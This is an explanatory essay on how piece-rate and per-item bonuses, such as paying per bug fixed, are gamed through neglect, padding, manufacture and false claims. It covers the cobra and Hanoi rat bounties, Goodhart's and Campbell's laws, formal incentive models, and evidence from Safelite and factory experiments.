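# Paying for counts of work: how bonuses per bug fixed and similar schemes are gamed, and how to design against it

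## The bonus per bug and the four ways to game a count

Organisations often judge or pay people by a count metric, which is a count of what they produce, such as bugs (faults in a program) fixed, lines of code written, reports filed or tests passed. The person who sets the metric usually has a true goal that is harder to measure, such as reliable software. People can often game the metric, which means raising the count in ways that don't help the true goal or that damage it. The standard example in software is the bonus per bug, where a manager pays staff for each bug they find and fix, and programmers start writing bugs to collect the bonus.

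### The minivan and the Defect Black Market

The story is famous because of *Dilbert*, Scott Adams's newspaper comic about office life. In a 1995 strip, retold in ESJ's *Write Yourself a Minivan* (1998), the boss offers $10 for every bug a developer finds and fixes, and a programmer named Wally sets out to write enough bugs to buy himself a minivan. Adams used the idea again in his book *The Dilbert Principle*, in a passage that a reader quoted on The Daily WTF, a website that collects stories of software projects gone wrong. In this version, testers get $20 for each bug they find and programmers get $20 for each one they fix. An underground trade in bugs starts at once, and the manager reconsiders after one employee makes $1,700, the bonus for 85 bugs, in the first week.

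The fullest account of a supposedly real case is Visual Studio Magazine's *The Defect Black Market*, a column by Alex Papadimoulis, who published The Daily WTF. It concerns a midsize warehousing and transport company in Northern California that was overhauling its logistics software. The chief technology officer announced that for every bug fixed, the tester who found it and the programmer who fixed it would each get $10. In the first two days, the scheme worked as intended. On the first day, testers and programmers made $30 to $40 each from ordinary work. On the second, testers double-checked their test cases, programmers worked through lunch, and the average bonus rose to $50.

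By the fourth day, few bugs were left to find. Testers kept rerunning the same cases to find a handful of faults, while programmers kept reloading the list of unassigned bugs to grab whatever appeared. At lunch, programmers began pairing off with testers. That afternoon the programmers stopped hunting for bugs to fix and went back to writing new features and reorganising old code. The code they released contained small, obscure faults that were easy to overlook, but the testers found them very quickly and the programmers fixed them just as fast. The average bonus that day was $120, or twelve bugs per person, compared with three or four bugs on the first day.

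Damon, the programmer at the centre of the story, stayed out of it until he could no longer stand watching his colleagues profit and brag. A tester, whose job was to catch Damon's errors, then showed him how they could both make money from them. If Damon wrote "Or" where the code for checking a sender's address needed "And", eight test cases would fail, the tester would log eight bugs, and each of them would collect $80. Using the unchecked address somewhere else would make six more cases fail, bringing the total to $140 each. Damon was still hesitating when the officer cancelled the bonus. The two small edits would have cost the company $280 because it was paying for each failed test rather than each mistake.

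There are reasons to doubt this story. The company is unnamed, and the column offered readers $100 for each tale it printed. Damon gives in "by the sixth day" of a scheme that lasted only five. Readers of The Daily WTF noticed that the plot is also close to the one in *The Dilbert Principle*, and one said he had heard the same story several times about other companies and industries. Raymond Chen, a longtime Windows developer at Microsoft, opened *Yet another experiment in motivating people to find and fix bugs* (2009) by saying that everybody had probably heard of some project like this, but he did not name one.

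The only other evidence is an anecdote posted in December 1998 to the Midrange System Mailing List, a forum for computer professionals. The contributor recalled that a former client, a medium-sized consulting firm, had started a year-end bonus based partly on documenting and fixing bugs in the firm's own programs. The following year the staff produced "about a ten-fold increase". A user who signed as blair replied that this sounded like the *Dilbert* strip. The staff may well have been planting bugs, as in the strip, but the count would also rise sharply if programmers who used to fix slips without mentioning them began writing each one up. The contributor gave no figures that could distinguish between the two explanations.

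The evidence that programmers commonly respond to bug bonuses by deliberately writing bugs consists of a cartoon, a reader's story and a secondhand recollection. This behavior is easy to believe, since a programmer can create a bug in seconds and knows exactly where to find it, but how often anyone has done it is unknown.

### Cobras in India, rats in Hanoi

Economists have an older pair of stories on the same pattern, and one of them has much better support than the other.

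The "cobra effect", in which a scheme worsens the problem it is meant to solve, takes its name from a famous story about a bounty. Bibek Debroy, in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019), called the story apocryphal and said there was "little historical evidence" for it. In the usual version, which the finance professor Vikas Mehrotra told on a 2012 episode of the radio show Freakonomics, a British official in colonial Delhi put a bounty on cobras, and some residents began farming them. When the official cancelled the bounty, the farmers released their snakes, which left the city with more cobras than before.

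*How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the conservation group Friends of Snakes Society, reports that the German economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in 2001 from an anecdote he had not checked. The group searched newspapers and government files from the period and traced the rumour to Madras, where the government began paying two annas for each venomous snake in 1872. People killed 74 snakes for the reward in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. The year's rewards cost £15,728, and in May 1873 the government halved the rate and restricted it to cobras. A London newspaper mentioned an allegation that some people were breeding cobras for the money, but doubted it because wild cobras seemed so plentiful on uncultivated land. By 1877 officials in Bombay were arguing that a higher reward would "put a premium on breeding them", though they cited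 no case of anyone doing it.

In 1887 the Bombay government asked the local natural history society whether people were breeding snakes for the reward. Its secretary thought breeding in captivity "highly improbable" and had never known cobras to do it. He suspected that the rumour came from people who collected wild eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and would earn the reward. The Friends of Snakes Society also cites Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official who wrote in 1891 that breeding snakes would never pay. The group thinks his support for bounties makes him more credible, but it makes him a less reliable witness than the naturalists, because it gave him a reason to dismiss the main objection to bounties. The group found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution, which does not prove that nobody ever bred a cobra but leaves the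 Delhi story without evidence. The Madras figures are also a reason for auditors not to assume that a sharp rise in a count means fraud, since the count there rose more than five-thousandfold in a year, most likely because people killed a great many snakes.

The Hanoi story is different, because a historian has researched it in the archives. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Michael Vann told Franceschini that in 1995 he opened a French colonial file of about a hundred forms listing rats killed in two districts of Hanoi between April and July 1902. The daily kills rose from a few hundred to between 7,000 and 14,000, peaked at more than 20,000, and then dwindled to nothing. The file didn't explain why, and Vann spent some two decades piecing together an explanation from collections in France and Hanoi. Rats had moved into the sewers the French had built under their quarter of the city, and doctors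 had just learned that rat fleas carry plague. The city paid a few cents for each rat's tail that people brought in. After about three months, officials discovered that residents were farming rats, cutting off the tails and letting the animals go to breed, and that a network was smuggling rats into the city from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region.

Vann's evidence shows that people farmed rats for the bounty, but it is much weaker on how many did. On Freakonomics he described a health official finding a rat farm in a village just outside the city limits. In that account, the large daily kills were made by hired exterminators who were at work before the bounty began. In the later interview he links the hundreds of thousands of dead rats to the bounty. Until the order of events is clear, the peak of 20,000 can't be taken as a measure of the fraud. Vann has suggested renaming the cobra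 effect the "rat effect", which is reasonable given the evidence.

### Neglect, padding, manufacture and false claims

These stories mix several ways of gaming a count, which are worth separating because they cost the payer different amounts and leave different traces.

Neglect means moving effort away from work that nobody counts. On the morning of the fourth day, the programmers in the Defect Black Market neglected building features and kept reloading the bug list instead. A commenter on The Daily WTF described a similar problem at his workplace. His employer paid staff for keeping the number of bugs in code sent to the testers below a set figure. The surest way to meet the target was to send no code, so a team that finished early had a financial reason to hold its code back.

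Padding means getting more countable items out of the same work, by choosing easy ones, splitting one into several, or relabelling things so that they qualify. Damon's single wrong word, logged as eight bugs, would have been padding as well as sabotage. Lines of code are even easier to pad. Another commenter, whose chief executive had proposed bonuses per line and per character, boasted that he could stretch a one-line instruction into a file of 3,000 lines. The Scrum.org post *When Bugs Become an Organizational Smell + Problem* (2025) describes relabelling at a workplace that tied individual bonuses to the number of high-priority bugs. Staff responded by manipulating the priorities.

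Manufacture means creating the items that the scheme then counts. The clearest example is a programmer who plants a bug in order to fix it, and the best-documented parallel is rats farmed for a bounty. Programmers can also manufacture bugs without planning or even deciding to, and no single bug would then look like fraud. Willison (2002), in *You can't win*, quoted Joel Spolsky's observation that a firm which rewards people for writing and fixing a lot of code favours the programmer who checks in sloppy work and repairs it over the one who takes the time to get it right.

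A false claim is a report of something that does not exist. A tester logs a fault that the program does not have, or an outsider sends a company an invented security flaw in the hope of a reward. The Hanoi residents who cut off a rat's tail and released the rat also made a false claim, because the tail was supposed to show that the rat was dead. The same Freakonomics episode describes a modern parallel at Fort Benning, an army base in Georgia that began paying hunters $40 per wild pig tail in 2007. A researcher who was tracking the pigs saw forms claiming 30 kills on a bare sandy hill where the army drove tanks, and a meat processor remembered callers asking him to save them tails. The evidence is thin here too, since the base's wildlife office had no record of fraud and most people who had heard the rumours doubted that it was widespread. The pig population did grow during the bounty, but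 false claims were not the main reason. A drought had ended, and the surviving pigs were eating the buckets of cafeteria leftovers that the base gave hunters as bait.

Manufacture deserves the most attention when designing a scheme, because it can leave the firm worse off than if it had offered no bonus. Padding mostly wastes the bonus. A false claim wastes the bonus and the time of whoever checks it. Neglect can do real harm, depending on what goes undone. With a planted bug, the firm pays a programmer to damage the product, a tester to find the damage, and the programmer again to undo it, plus $20 in bonuses. At best, the firm ends up with the program it would have had anyway. If the tester misses a planted bug or the programmer fixes it carelessly, customers get a worse one. Similarly, the extra rats in Hanoi were loose in a city that was afraid of plague.

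Some readers of the Defect Black Market thought this too gloomy. One argued on The Daily WTF that the bonus had succeeded, because the officer wanted the outstanding bugs fixed and staff fixed them for three days. He proposed opening the market whenever more than 50 bugs had built up and closing it when they were gone. He was right about the first three days, when real bugs were plentiful and finding one took no more effort than inventing one. Another reader pointed out that, under his proposal, staff would do nothing for months until there were enough bugs to open the market.

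### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and Strathern's sentence

Writers on metrics usually explain such cases by citing Goodhart's law, usually in words that Charles Goodhart did not write. Goodhart, a British economist, was talking about money. In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by targeting the money supply. The money in an economy can be added up in several ways, and each bank picked the total that had tracked national income most steadily. In Britain, economists at the Bank of England had fitted equations to past data and judged them good enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche soon had to re-examine that judgment against newer figures in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for whichever total a bank had chosen as its target.

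Goodhart remarked on this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year. His law states that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed ..." In a first-person account in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Later work gave it some support. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites a 1985 comparison of developed economies in which the targeted total behaved differently from the untargeted ones in every country. Goodhart (2006) applied the law, with its wording unchanged, to the European Central Bank.

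Campbell's law is named after Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments could find out whether their social programmes do any good. It is usually cited to his 1976 paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, though he had published versions of the idea before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on achievement tests. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test.

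The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people know as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 essay about audit in British universities. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's or Campbell's, but it leaves out much of what they said. Goodhart's claim was about a relationship between two quantities. His law could hold without anyone faking the money supply; it was enough that the total, however accurately measured, no longer moved with incomes. He also wrote "will tend to", whereas Strathern's version allows no exceptions, so a reader who took it literally would have to reject every target. Campbell's claim goes further than either, because it covers damage to the work as well as to the number.

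If only Goodhart is right about a firm that pays a bonus per bug, its bug count becomes a poor measure of software quality, and a manager who notices can look at something else. If Campbell is right as well, the software itself gets worse. Goodhart also says, though the popular version leaves this out, that people who announce a target often want to show that it has been met. They may tolerate manipulation they can see so that they can claim success.

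## Predicting what a payment per item will produce

A manager can predict much of this gaming before launching a scheme by working out what each way of raising the count would pay per hour. Suppose a firm offers programmers $20 for each bug they fix. A hard bug takes ten hours to fix, and fixing it is worth $2,000 to the firm. An easy bug takes one hour, and fixing it is worth $50. A programmer can also plant a bug and remove it in 15 minutes, which at best leaves the firm no better off.

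| Work | Time per bug | Worth to the firm | Bonus per hour | Worth per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a hard bug | 10 hours | $2,000 | $2 | $200 |
| Fixing an easy bug | 1 hour | $50 | $20 | $50 |
| Planting and removing a bug | 15 minutes | $0 at best | $80 | $0 at best |

Ranked by bonus per hour, the three activities fall in the reverse of the order the firm would choose. In a 40-hour week, a programmer would produce $8,000 of value and collect $80 in bonuses by fixing hard bugs, or produce nothing and collect $3,200 by planting bugs. Changing the size of the bonus doesn't change the order. At $5 a bug, the activities pay 50 cents, $5 and $20 an hour, so planting bugs still pays forty times as much as fixing hard ones.

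The other kinds of gaming fit into the same table. A programmer who logs one easy bug as four earns $80 for the hour, as much as from planting bugs. Writing up a fault that doesn't exist might take five minutes, which comes to $240 an hour if nobody checks. Reviewing a colleague's code earns no bonus, however many faults it prevents, so the manager should expect people to neglect it.

The figures also change as a scheme runs, because programmers use up the real bugs but can always plant more. While easy bugs are plentiful, a programmer can make $20 an hour honestly. Once each bug takes four hours to find, honest work pays $4 an hour, while planting bugs still pays $80. This is what happens in the story of the Defect Black Market. A manager should therefore calculate the figures for the scheme's third month as well as its first week.

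Pay per hour shows which way a bonus pushes people. It doesn't show how far they will go, since programmers also have salaries, consciences and limited energy, or whether some smaller bonus would still be worth paying. Economists use a simple model to answer those two questions.

### Distortion as an angle

The model comes from work by the economists George Baker and Robert Gibbons. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives a short version with two kinds of work. The worker does a₁ of one kind and a₂ of the other, and a stands for the pair. The value to the firm is f·a, or f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the values of one unit of each kind. The count is g·a, where g₁ and g₂ are the amounts by which one unit of each kind raises it. Pay is s + b(g·a), a salary s plus a piece rate b (the incentive strength) for each item counted. Effort costs the worker ½a·a, or ½(a₁² +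 a₂²), so each extra unit of a given kind of work is more tiring than the one before. Luck affects both the value and the count, but it averages out for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

The worker chooses the amounts of work that maximize pay minus the cost of effort. One more unit of the first kind adds bg₁ to pay and a₁ to the cost of effort, so the worker keeps going until a₁ = bg₁. The same reasoning gives a₂ = bg₂, so a = bg. This result doesn't depend on the firm's values, f. The worker divides effort according to how much each kind of work raises the count, and a higher bonus increases both kinds in the same proportion.

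The firm and the worker together gain the value produced minus the cost of the effort, which economists call the surplus. Pay only moves money from one to the other, and they can share the surplus however they like by adjusting the salary. Putting a = bg into value minus cost gives b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g). This is largest when f·g = b(g·g), so the best bonus rate is

b* = (f·g)/(g·g).

At that rate the surplus is (f·g)²/(2g·g). We can judge this against the surplus the firm would get if it could observe effort and specify it. Thiele (2007) works through this case in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*. The firm would ask for a = f, and the surplus would be ½f·f, or ½|f|², where |f| is the length of f drawn as an arrow.

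If g is also drawn as an arrow, and θ is the angle between f and g, then f·g equals |f||g|cos θ. The best bonus rate is then (|f|/|g|)cos θ, and it produces a surplus of ½|f|²cos²θ. So cos²θ is the share of the possible surplus that the firm gets by paying on this count at the best rate. The angle measures the distortion. At 0° the count gives each kind of work its proper relative weight, and nothing is lost. At 30° the firm loses a quarter of the possible surplus, at 45° half and at 60° three quarters. At 90° no bonus on that count does any good.

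The fraction |f|/|g| only adjusts for units. If the firm starts recording every bug as ten items, it should pay a tenth as much per item, and nothing else changes. Changing the rate can't fix a bad angle, though. If a firm counts the wrong things, raising or lowering the bonus will get it more or less of the wrong mixture of work.

Managers often choose a count because it has tracked results well in the past, which can mislead them. Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up this confusion. A division's earnings and its firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle moves both, yet a manager whose bonus depends on earnings may still neglect the long-term work that the share price reflects. Similarly, a software firm may fix more bugs and earn more revenue in busy quarters, but paying for bug fixes won't make a quarter busy. The effect of a bonus depends on which actions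 it leads people to take, and past correlation reveals little about that. This is one way Goodhart's law can arise, because paying for a number changes the mix of work behind it.

### A bonus when programmers can neglect or plant

A programmer can do two useful things, fix bugs and write careful code that prevents them. A unit of either is worth 1 to the firm, but only fixing raises the count. In the model, f = (1,1) and g = (1,0), so the best bonus is b* = 1. The programmer then does one unit of fixing and no prevention. The value is 1 and the effort costs ½, which leaves a surplus of ½. With one unit of each, the value would be 2, the effort would cost 1, and the surplus would be 1. Half the possible surplus is lost, as expected for an angle of 45° between f and g.

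If the firm raises the bonus to 2, the programmer does two units of fixing, worth 2, at an effort cost of 2, and the surplus falls to zero. A firm that can count only fixes should still pay the full value of a fix in this case. The distortion limits what that bonus can achieve but does not make it harmful.

That changes once the programmer can plant bugs. Let planting be a third action that raises the count by 1 per unit, like fixing, and does harm h to the firm. Now f = (1,1,−h) and g = (1,0,1). Multiplying out, f·g = 1 − h and g·g = 2, so

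b* = (1 − h)/2.

At any positive rate b, the programmer plants one bug for every real one they fix, because both raise the count equally and take the same effort. The surplus is then b(1 − h) − b².

| Harm per planted bug (h) | Best bonus (b*) | Surplus at the best bonus | Surplus if the firm pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| ½ | ¼ | 1/16 | −½ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The right-hand column is for a manager who overlooked planting, calculated the best bonus from fixing and prevention alone, and paid 1. That manager expects a surplus of ½ but gets zero or a loss. When h = 1, f and g are at right angles and every positive bonus loses money. When h is above 1, the formula gives a negative rate, but programmers would stop recording fixes if the firm charged them for each one, so the best rate is still zero.

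Planting is wasteful even when it does no direct harm. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel prize lecture, the economist Bengt Holmström (2016) gives the example of a worker who can raise the measure either by doing the job or by manipulation that is worth nothing. The firm ends up paying for both. Thiele repeats a report that AT&T once rewarded software engineers for the number of lines they wrote and received programs longer than they needed to be.

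For a real scheme, h is the harm from one planted bug divided by the value of one real fix. Suppose a real fix is worth $100, and for every ten planted bugs that earn a bonus, one more gets past the testers and does $1,000 of damage to customers. The expected harm is $100 per bonus paid for a planted bug, so h = 1 and the firm should pay no bonus. Counting the time testers spend looking for planted bugs would raise h.

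The table also makes bonuses look better than they are, because it assumes that planting a bug takes as much effort as fixing one. If planting takes only a fraction c of the effort, the same calculation gives a best bonus of b* = (c − h)/(c + 1), which reaches zero at h = c. In the pay-per-hour example, planting took a quarter as long as fixing an easy bug. With c = ¼, the programmer plants four bugs for every real one fixed, and the firm should abandon the bonus once a planted bug does a quarter as much harm as a real fix does good.

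A manager who looks only at the individual items can easily set h too low. Holmström describes the scandal at Wells Fargo, an American bank that pushed its branch managers hard to sell extra products to existing customers. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. He cites figures showing that the fake accounts cost customers about $2.50 each and brought the bank about $2.6 million in profit. Those figures alone would suggest an h close to zero. When the practice became public, the bank paid $185 million in penalties, thousands of employees were fired or resigned, and the chief executive left. Holmström thinks the damage to the bank's reputation cost more than all of that. An estimate of h for a bug bonus should likewise include the harm that would follow if customers learned that programmers had been planting bugs in the product.

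### When counted work displaces other work

A bonus causes less neglect in this model than in most workplaces. The programmer did no prevention even when the bonus was zero, so raising the bonus could not reduce it. Most programmers do some uncounted work because they like it or think it is part of the job, and a bonus for something else can lead them to do less of it.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model (*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, 1991), tasks compete for the worker's attention, so more effort on one makes effort on another harder. They give a formula for the best bonus when the firm can measure one task but not the other. If the worker still does some of both and luck plays no part, the formula simplifies to the value of one more unit of counted work minus the value of the uncounted work that unit displaces.

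Suppose an extra easy fix is worth $50 and takes half an hour away from code review, which is worth $60 an hour. The best bonus is the value of the fix minus the value of the lost review, or $50 − $30 = $20. If the fix takes a whole hour away from review, the lost review is worth $10 more than the fix, and the firm should pay no bonus. A bonus would fail in that case because it draws the programmer away from more valuable work, even if every fix is useful and nobody plants bugs or pads the count.

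In the extreme case, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best. They use the example of a contractor remodelling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. The proof needs three conditions:

- Attention comes from a single pool, so the effort of the job depends only on the total time the contractor spends.
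- The contractor is willing to work up to a certain number of hours without any bonus, and doesn't mind how to divide them.
- The unmeasured part of the job is essential, so that without it the work is worth nothing to the homeowner.

Any bonus for speed, however small, leads the contractor to spend all the time on speed, which makes the job worthless. If there is a penalty for speed, the contractor spends no time on finishing promptly. With a fixed wage, the contractor puts in the hours and divides them as the homeowner asks. The result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

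Suppose a programmer will work 40 hours a week for a salary, and the week's work is worth $100 times the square root of the product of hours spent on careful design and hours spent fixing bugs. If the programmer splits the week evenly, the work is worth $100 × √(20 × 20), or $2,000. With a bonus for fixing bugs, the programmer spends all 40 hours, and perhaps a few more, on bugs. That leaves no time for design, so the work is worth $0.

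A bonus of one cent does this in the model because the programmer has no preference between the tasks. Real programmers often care about design and would give up some bonus to keep doing it, so such a small bonus is unlikely to have the same effect on them. The more useful lesson from the proof is that the danger depends on how easily people can switch between tasks and how badly the firm needs the uncounted one. It is greatest in jobs where one person does both tasks and largely decides how to spend the day.

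A firm can pay some bonus on quantity even if it measures quality poorly. Holmström considers a salesperson whose sales are easy to count but whose effect on the firm's reputation shows up only in patchy customer feedback. If selling and looking after customers draw on the same time, and the firm needs both, it must reward them at the same rate or the salesperson will drop one. That rate has to be low because the feedback is unreliable, and it falls to zero if there is no feedback.

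A firm can also separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it should group easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, and offer strong incentives only in the first. This works if the tasks can be separated. A bonus for a programmer who only fixes bugs can't draw them away from design work, though it could still give a friend on the design team a reason to leave faults in.

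Fixed wages also have a drawback that doesn't appear in the contractor example. They work only if people will do a reasonable amount without a bonus. If they won't, the firm has to choose between a fixed wage that gets too little work and a bonus that gets the wrong kind, and the bonus may be less harmful.

Pay practices broadly fit the theory. In a survey of the research, Prendergast (1999) noted the theory's prediction that employers will typically not pay for complex jobs by explicit formula, and Holmström observes that most employees are on fixed pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein's study of firms selling electronic components. The firms that found individual sales hardest to measure were the most likely to use employed salespeople on fixed wages instead of independent agents on commission. None of this shows that the theory is the reason for these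 practices. For instance, homeowners seldom pay contractors extra for finishing on time, but Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that this may be because home building plans change so often that an agreed deadline would soon be void.

### How the answer changes with the assumptions

These calculations assume a worker who doesn't mind risk, feels no guilt and deals with the firm only once. Economists have relaxed all three assumptions, and Georgiadis (2022) surveys the wider literature in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*.

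Risk lowers the best bonus rate. Bug counts depend heavily on luck, since one programmer may inherit an old module full of simple faults and another a clean one with a single baffling fault. A worker who dislikes uncertain pay will want a higher salary to accept it. If r is the strength of that dislike and σ² is the variance that luck adds to the count, the best rate in the Baker–Gibbons model becomes (f·g)/(g·g + rσ²). In the example with fixing and prevention, rσ² = 1 cuts the best rate from 1 to ½. The weaker bonus reduces the worker's risk but leaves the angle and the worker's mixture of effort unchanged.

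The best rate is higher when more of the staff are honest. Holmström notes that workers may dislike manipulation on moral grounds, but expects them to turn to it if the firm pushes the measure too hard. Suppose that only a share q of programmers would ever plant a bug, and that planting one takes as much effort as fixing one. The best rate is then (1 − qh)/(1 + q). With one programmer in ten willing to plant bugs and h = 1, it is about 0.82, close to the full value of a fix. A firm with mostly honest staff can therefore pay a bonus that would cause heavy losses with dishonest staff.

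q may rise once the scheme is running, as reluctant programmers like Damon watch their colleagues profit. If everyone at the firm began planting bugs, the bonus of 0.82 would turn into a loss of about 0.67 per programmer. The manager needs to guess how many people would plant bugs after seeing others get away with it, which is likely to be more than on the first day.

A firm that employs the same programmers for years can use judgement as well as a count. Their manager will eventually notice whose code keeps breaking, even if no formula could capture it. Gibbons gives the example of Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer well known for its piece rates, where about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on the supervisor's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Workers have to trust the firm to pay such a bonus, because no court could enforce it. Baker, Gibbons and Kevin Murphy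 show in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* that this kind of judgement can reduce the distortion from an imperfect count, but that it stops working when the objective measure is nearly perfect. The firm could then break its promise and rely on the measure alone, so workers have no reason to believe the promise.

The form of the payment also affects when people do the work within a pay period. A piece rate pays the same for the next bug however many the programmer has already fixed. If the firm pays $400 for reaching 20 bugs in a month, a programmer who has fixed 20 gains nothing from a twenty-first and may save it for next month. One who has fixed only five with two days left is unlikely to reach the target and may also save bugs for next month. Holmström describes salespeople shifting sales between months for this reason.

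The best rate also depends on whether the firm can adjust salaries. In the example with fixing and prevention, a bonus of 1 gives the programmer the full value of each fix, so the firm gains only if it can pay a lower salary in return. Thiele shows that the best bonus is half as large when the firm can't take money back from the worker. The same reasoning applies when a manager adds a bonus to salaries that can't be cut, so the best bonus in the example is then ½ instead of 1.

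Finally, b need not be money. Holmström points out that people work to impress whoever decides on their promotion, which can distort their effort much as a bonus does. Just adding a number to what management watches can have a surprisingly strong effect. If a firm calculates that the best bonus is zero and cancels the payment, but keeps promoting the programmers with the most fixes, it is still rewarding the count.

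## When paying by the count works and when it does not

The best evidence for paying by the count comes from Safelite, an American company that replaces broken car windows. In 1994 and 1995 it switched its installers from hourly pay to pay per window fitted. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) found that output per worker rose by 44% and that profits rose too. Each window fitted was a sale, so the count was unusually close to what the company wanted.

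### Piece rates at Safelite

*Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)* (Hall, Lazear and Madigan, 2000) describes how the change began with a new computer system that let managers see how many windows each installer fitted. The average was 2.5 a day, although a windshield took less than an hour. Some installers spent time playing cards. Others drove to wrong addresses or arrived with the wrong glass, which the warehouse supplied on 10 to 20% of jobs.

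Safelite paid an average of $20 a window and guaranteed about $11 an hour to anyone who would have earned less on the piece rate. The rate varied by job; in expensive cities, for example, an installer earned $19 for an ordinary customer's window and $10 for a rental company's. An early version of the plan would have cut the guarantee by about 30% after twelve weeks, and many installers saw that version as a disguised pay cut.

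Lazear had monthly records for 3,707 installers over 19 months. Safelite introduced the scheme gradually, so most of them worked under both systems and he could compare each one's output before and after the switch. The working paper, *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear 1996), put the total gain at 36% and the gain for a given worker at 20%. Most of the gap between 36% and the later 44% seems to come from how he converted the regression result to a percentage. His regression measured output in logarithms and gave a coefficient of 0.36, which he read as 36%, but the exact conversion is e^0.36 − 1, or 43%. Converted the same way, the gain for a given worker is 22%.

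The rest of the gain came mainly from changes in who worked at Safelite. Naked Capitalism's *Edward Lazear* (2021) divides the gain about equally between extra effort and better workers, though Lazear attributed a little of it to the order in which Safelite moved people onto the scheme. About 3.5% of installers left in an average month, and the switch raised that by roughly 0.7 percentage points. Turnover did not rise among the most productive installers, who earned more under the piece rate and so had less reason to leave. A manager who plans to keep the same team should therefore expect a gain closer to 22% than 44%, even if the job is otherwise like Safelite's.

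Safelite's workers and owners both gained. A given installer's pay rose by 9.6%, about half the percentage rise in that installer's output. Average pay per window fell from $44.48 to $35.23, although this overstates the saving because Safelite started with the areas where wages were lowest.

Piece rates often tempt people to rush, but Safelite made rushing expensive. Most badly fitted windshields broke soon afterwards, and the company knew who had fitted them. That installer had to pay for new glass and fit it unpaid before getting any more paid work. Suppose rushing saves ten minutes, worth about $3, and adds a one-in-twenty chance that the glass will break. If new glass costs $100 and the repair takes an hour that would have earned $20, the expected penalty is $6, so rushing loses money. Under another system Safelite used, a randomly chosen colleague from the same shop did the repair unpaid.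 Colleagues pressed installers who caused too many repairs to improve or resign.

The study has no randomly chosen comparison group, and new managers had arrived shortly before the scheme began. Lazear adjusted for the month and year, but some of the gain could still be due to other changes the new managers made. He also called Safelite "only one data point" and said the case for piece rates seemed especially strong there.

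### What happens to quality when nobody checks

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested a bonus in five Chinese factories where workers faced no penalty for careless work. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarms. Managers recorded how many units each person finished, but inspected at most 5% of the units and did not record who made them. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every unit.

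After a period of ordinary work, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. The target was about 24% above average output, and the bonus was worth roughly 40% of base pay. Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised output by 16% and the defect rate by 72%. The encouraging letter alone raised output by 9%, which suggests trying something similar before paying for extra output.

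The effect depended on how the factory normally paid. Among workers on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29% and the defect rate by 97%. Among workers already on piece rates, output rose by less than 4% and the rise in defects was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that piece rates protect quality, because those workers may already have been cutting corners to earn their usual pay before the experiment started.

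Whether a firm should accept such a trade depends on how many defects it had to begin with. With the flat-wage figures, 100 units with one fault become 129 with about two and a half. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the firm gains as long as a fault costs less than about 19 times the profit on a good unit. If one unit in twenty was faulty at the start, the limit falls to just under four times. The cost of a fault may well be under the limit for a clock, but probably not for payroll software.

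Whether paying by the count works seems to depend largely on whether someone can see the quality of the work. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in one of the same factories. It found no loss of quality when a bonus rewarded quantity on tasks where managers could see the quality. They also cite a study of an economics journal that paid its referees to report on time. The referees' advice to the editor, who knew their names, was as good as before, but their comments to the authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

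People may also take care because they think someone is checking. In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (2012), Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues hired temporary workers to pack fundraising letters for two days. They paid 35 workers $9 an hour and another 31 workers $8 an hour plus 20 cents an envelope. The piece-rate workers packed no more envelopes than the hourly workers, but they made 0.20 record-keeping errors per envelope, compared with 0.49 for the hourly workers. They also made fewer serious mistakes, such as sending one donor's letter to another.

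The researchers suggest that workers expect an employer who can count envelopes to be good at checking them too. That belief is unlikely to last in a permanent job, where people learn what gets checked. And since the piece rate didn't raise output, we can learn little from the experiment about a bonus strong enough to make people hurry.

*Are financial incentives related to performance?* (Jenkins, Mitra and colleagues, 1998) combined 39 studies and found a correlation of 0.34 between financial incentives and the quantity of work, but none with its quality. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) pooled data from more than 212,000 people in schools, workplaces and sport. It found that incentives predicted quantity better than intrinsic motivation did, while intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the work for its own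 sake, predicted quality better.

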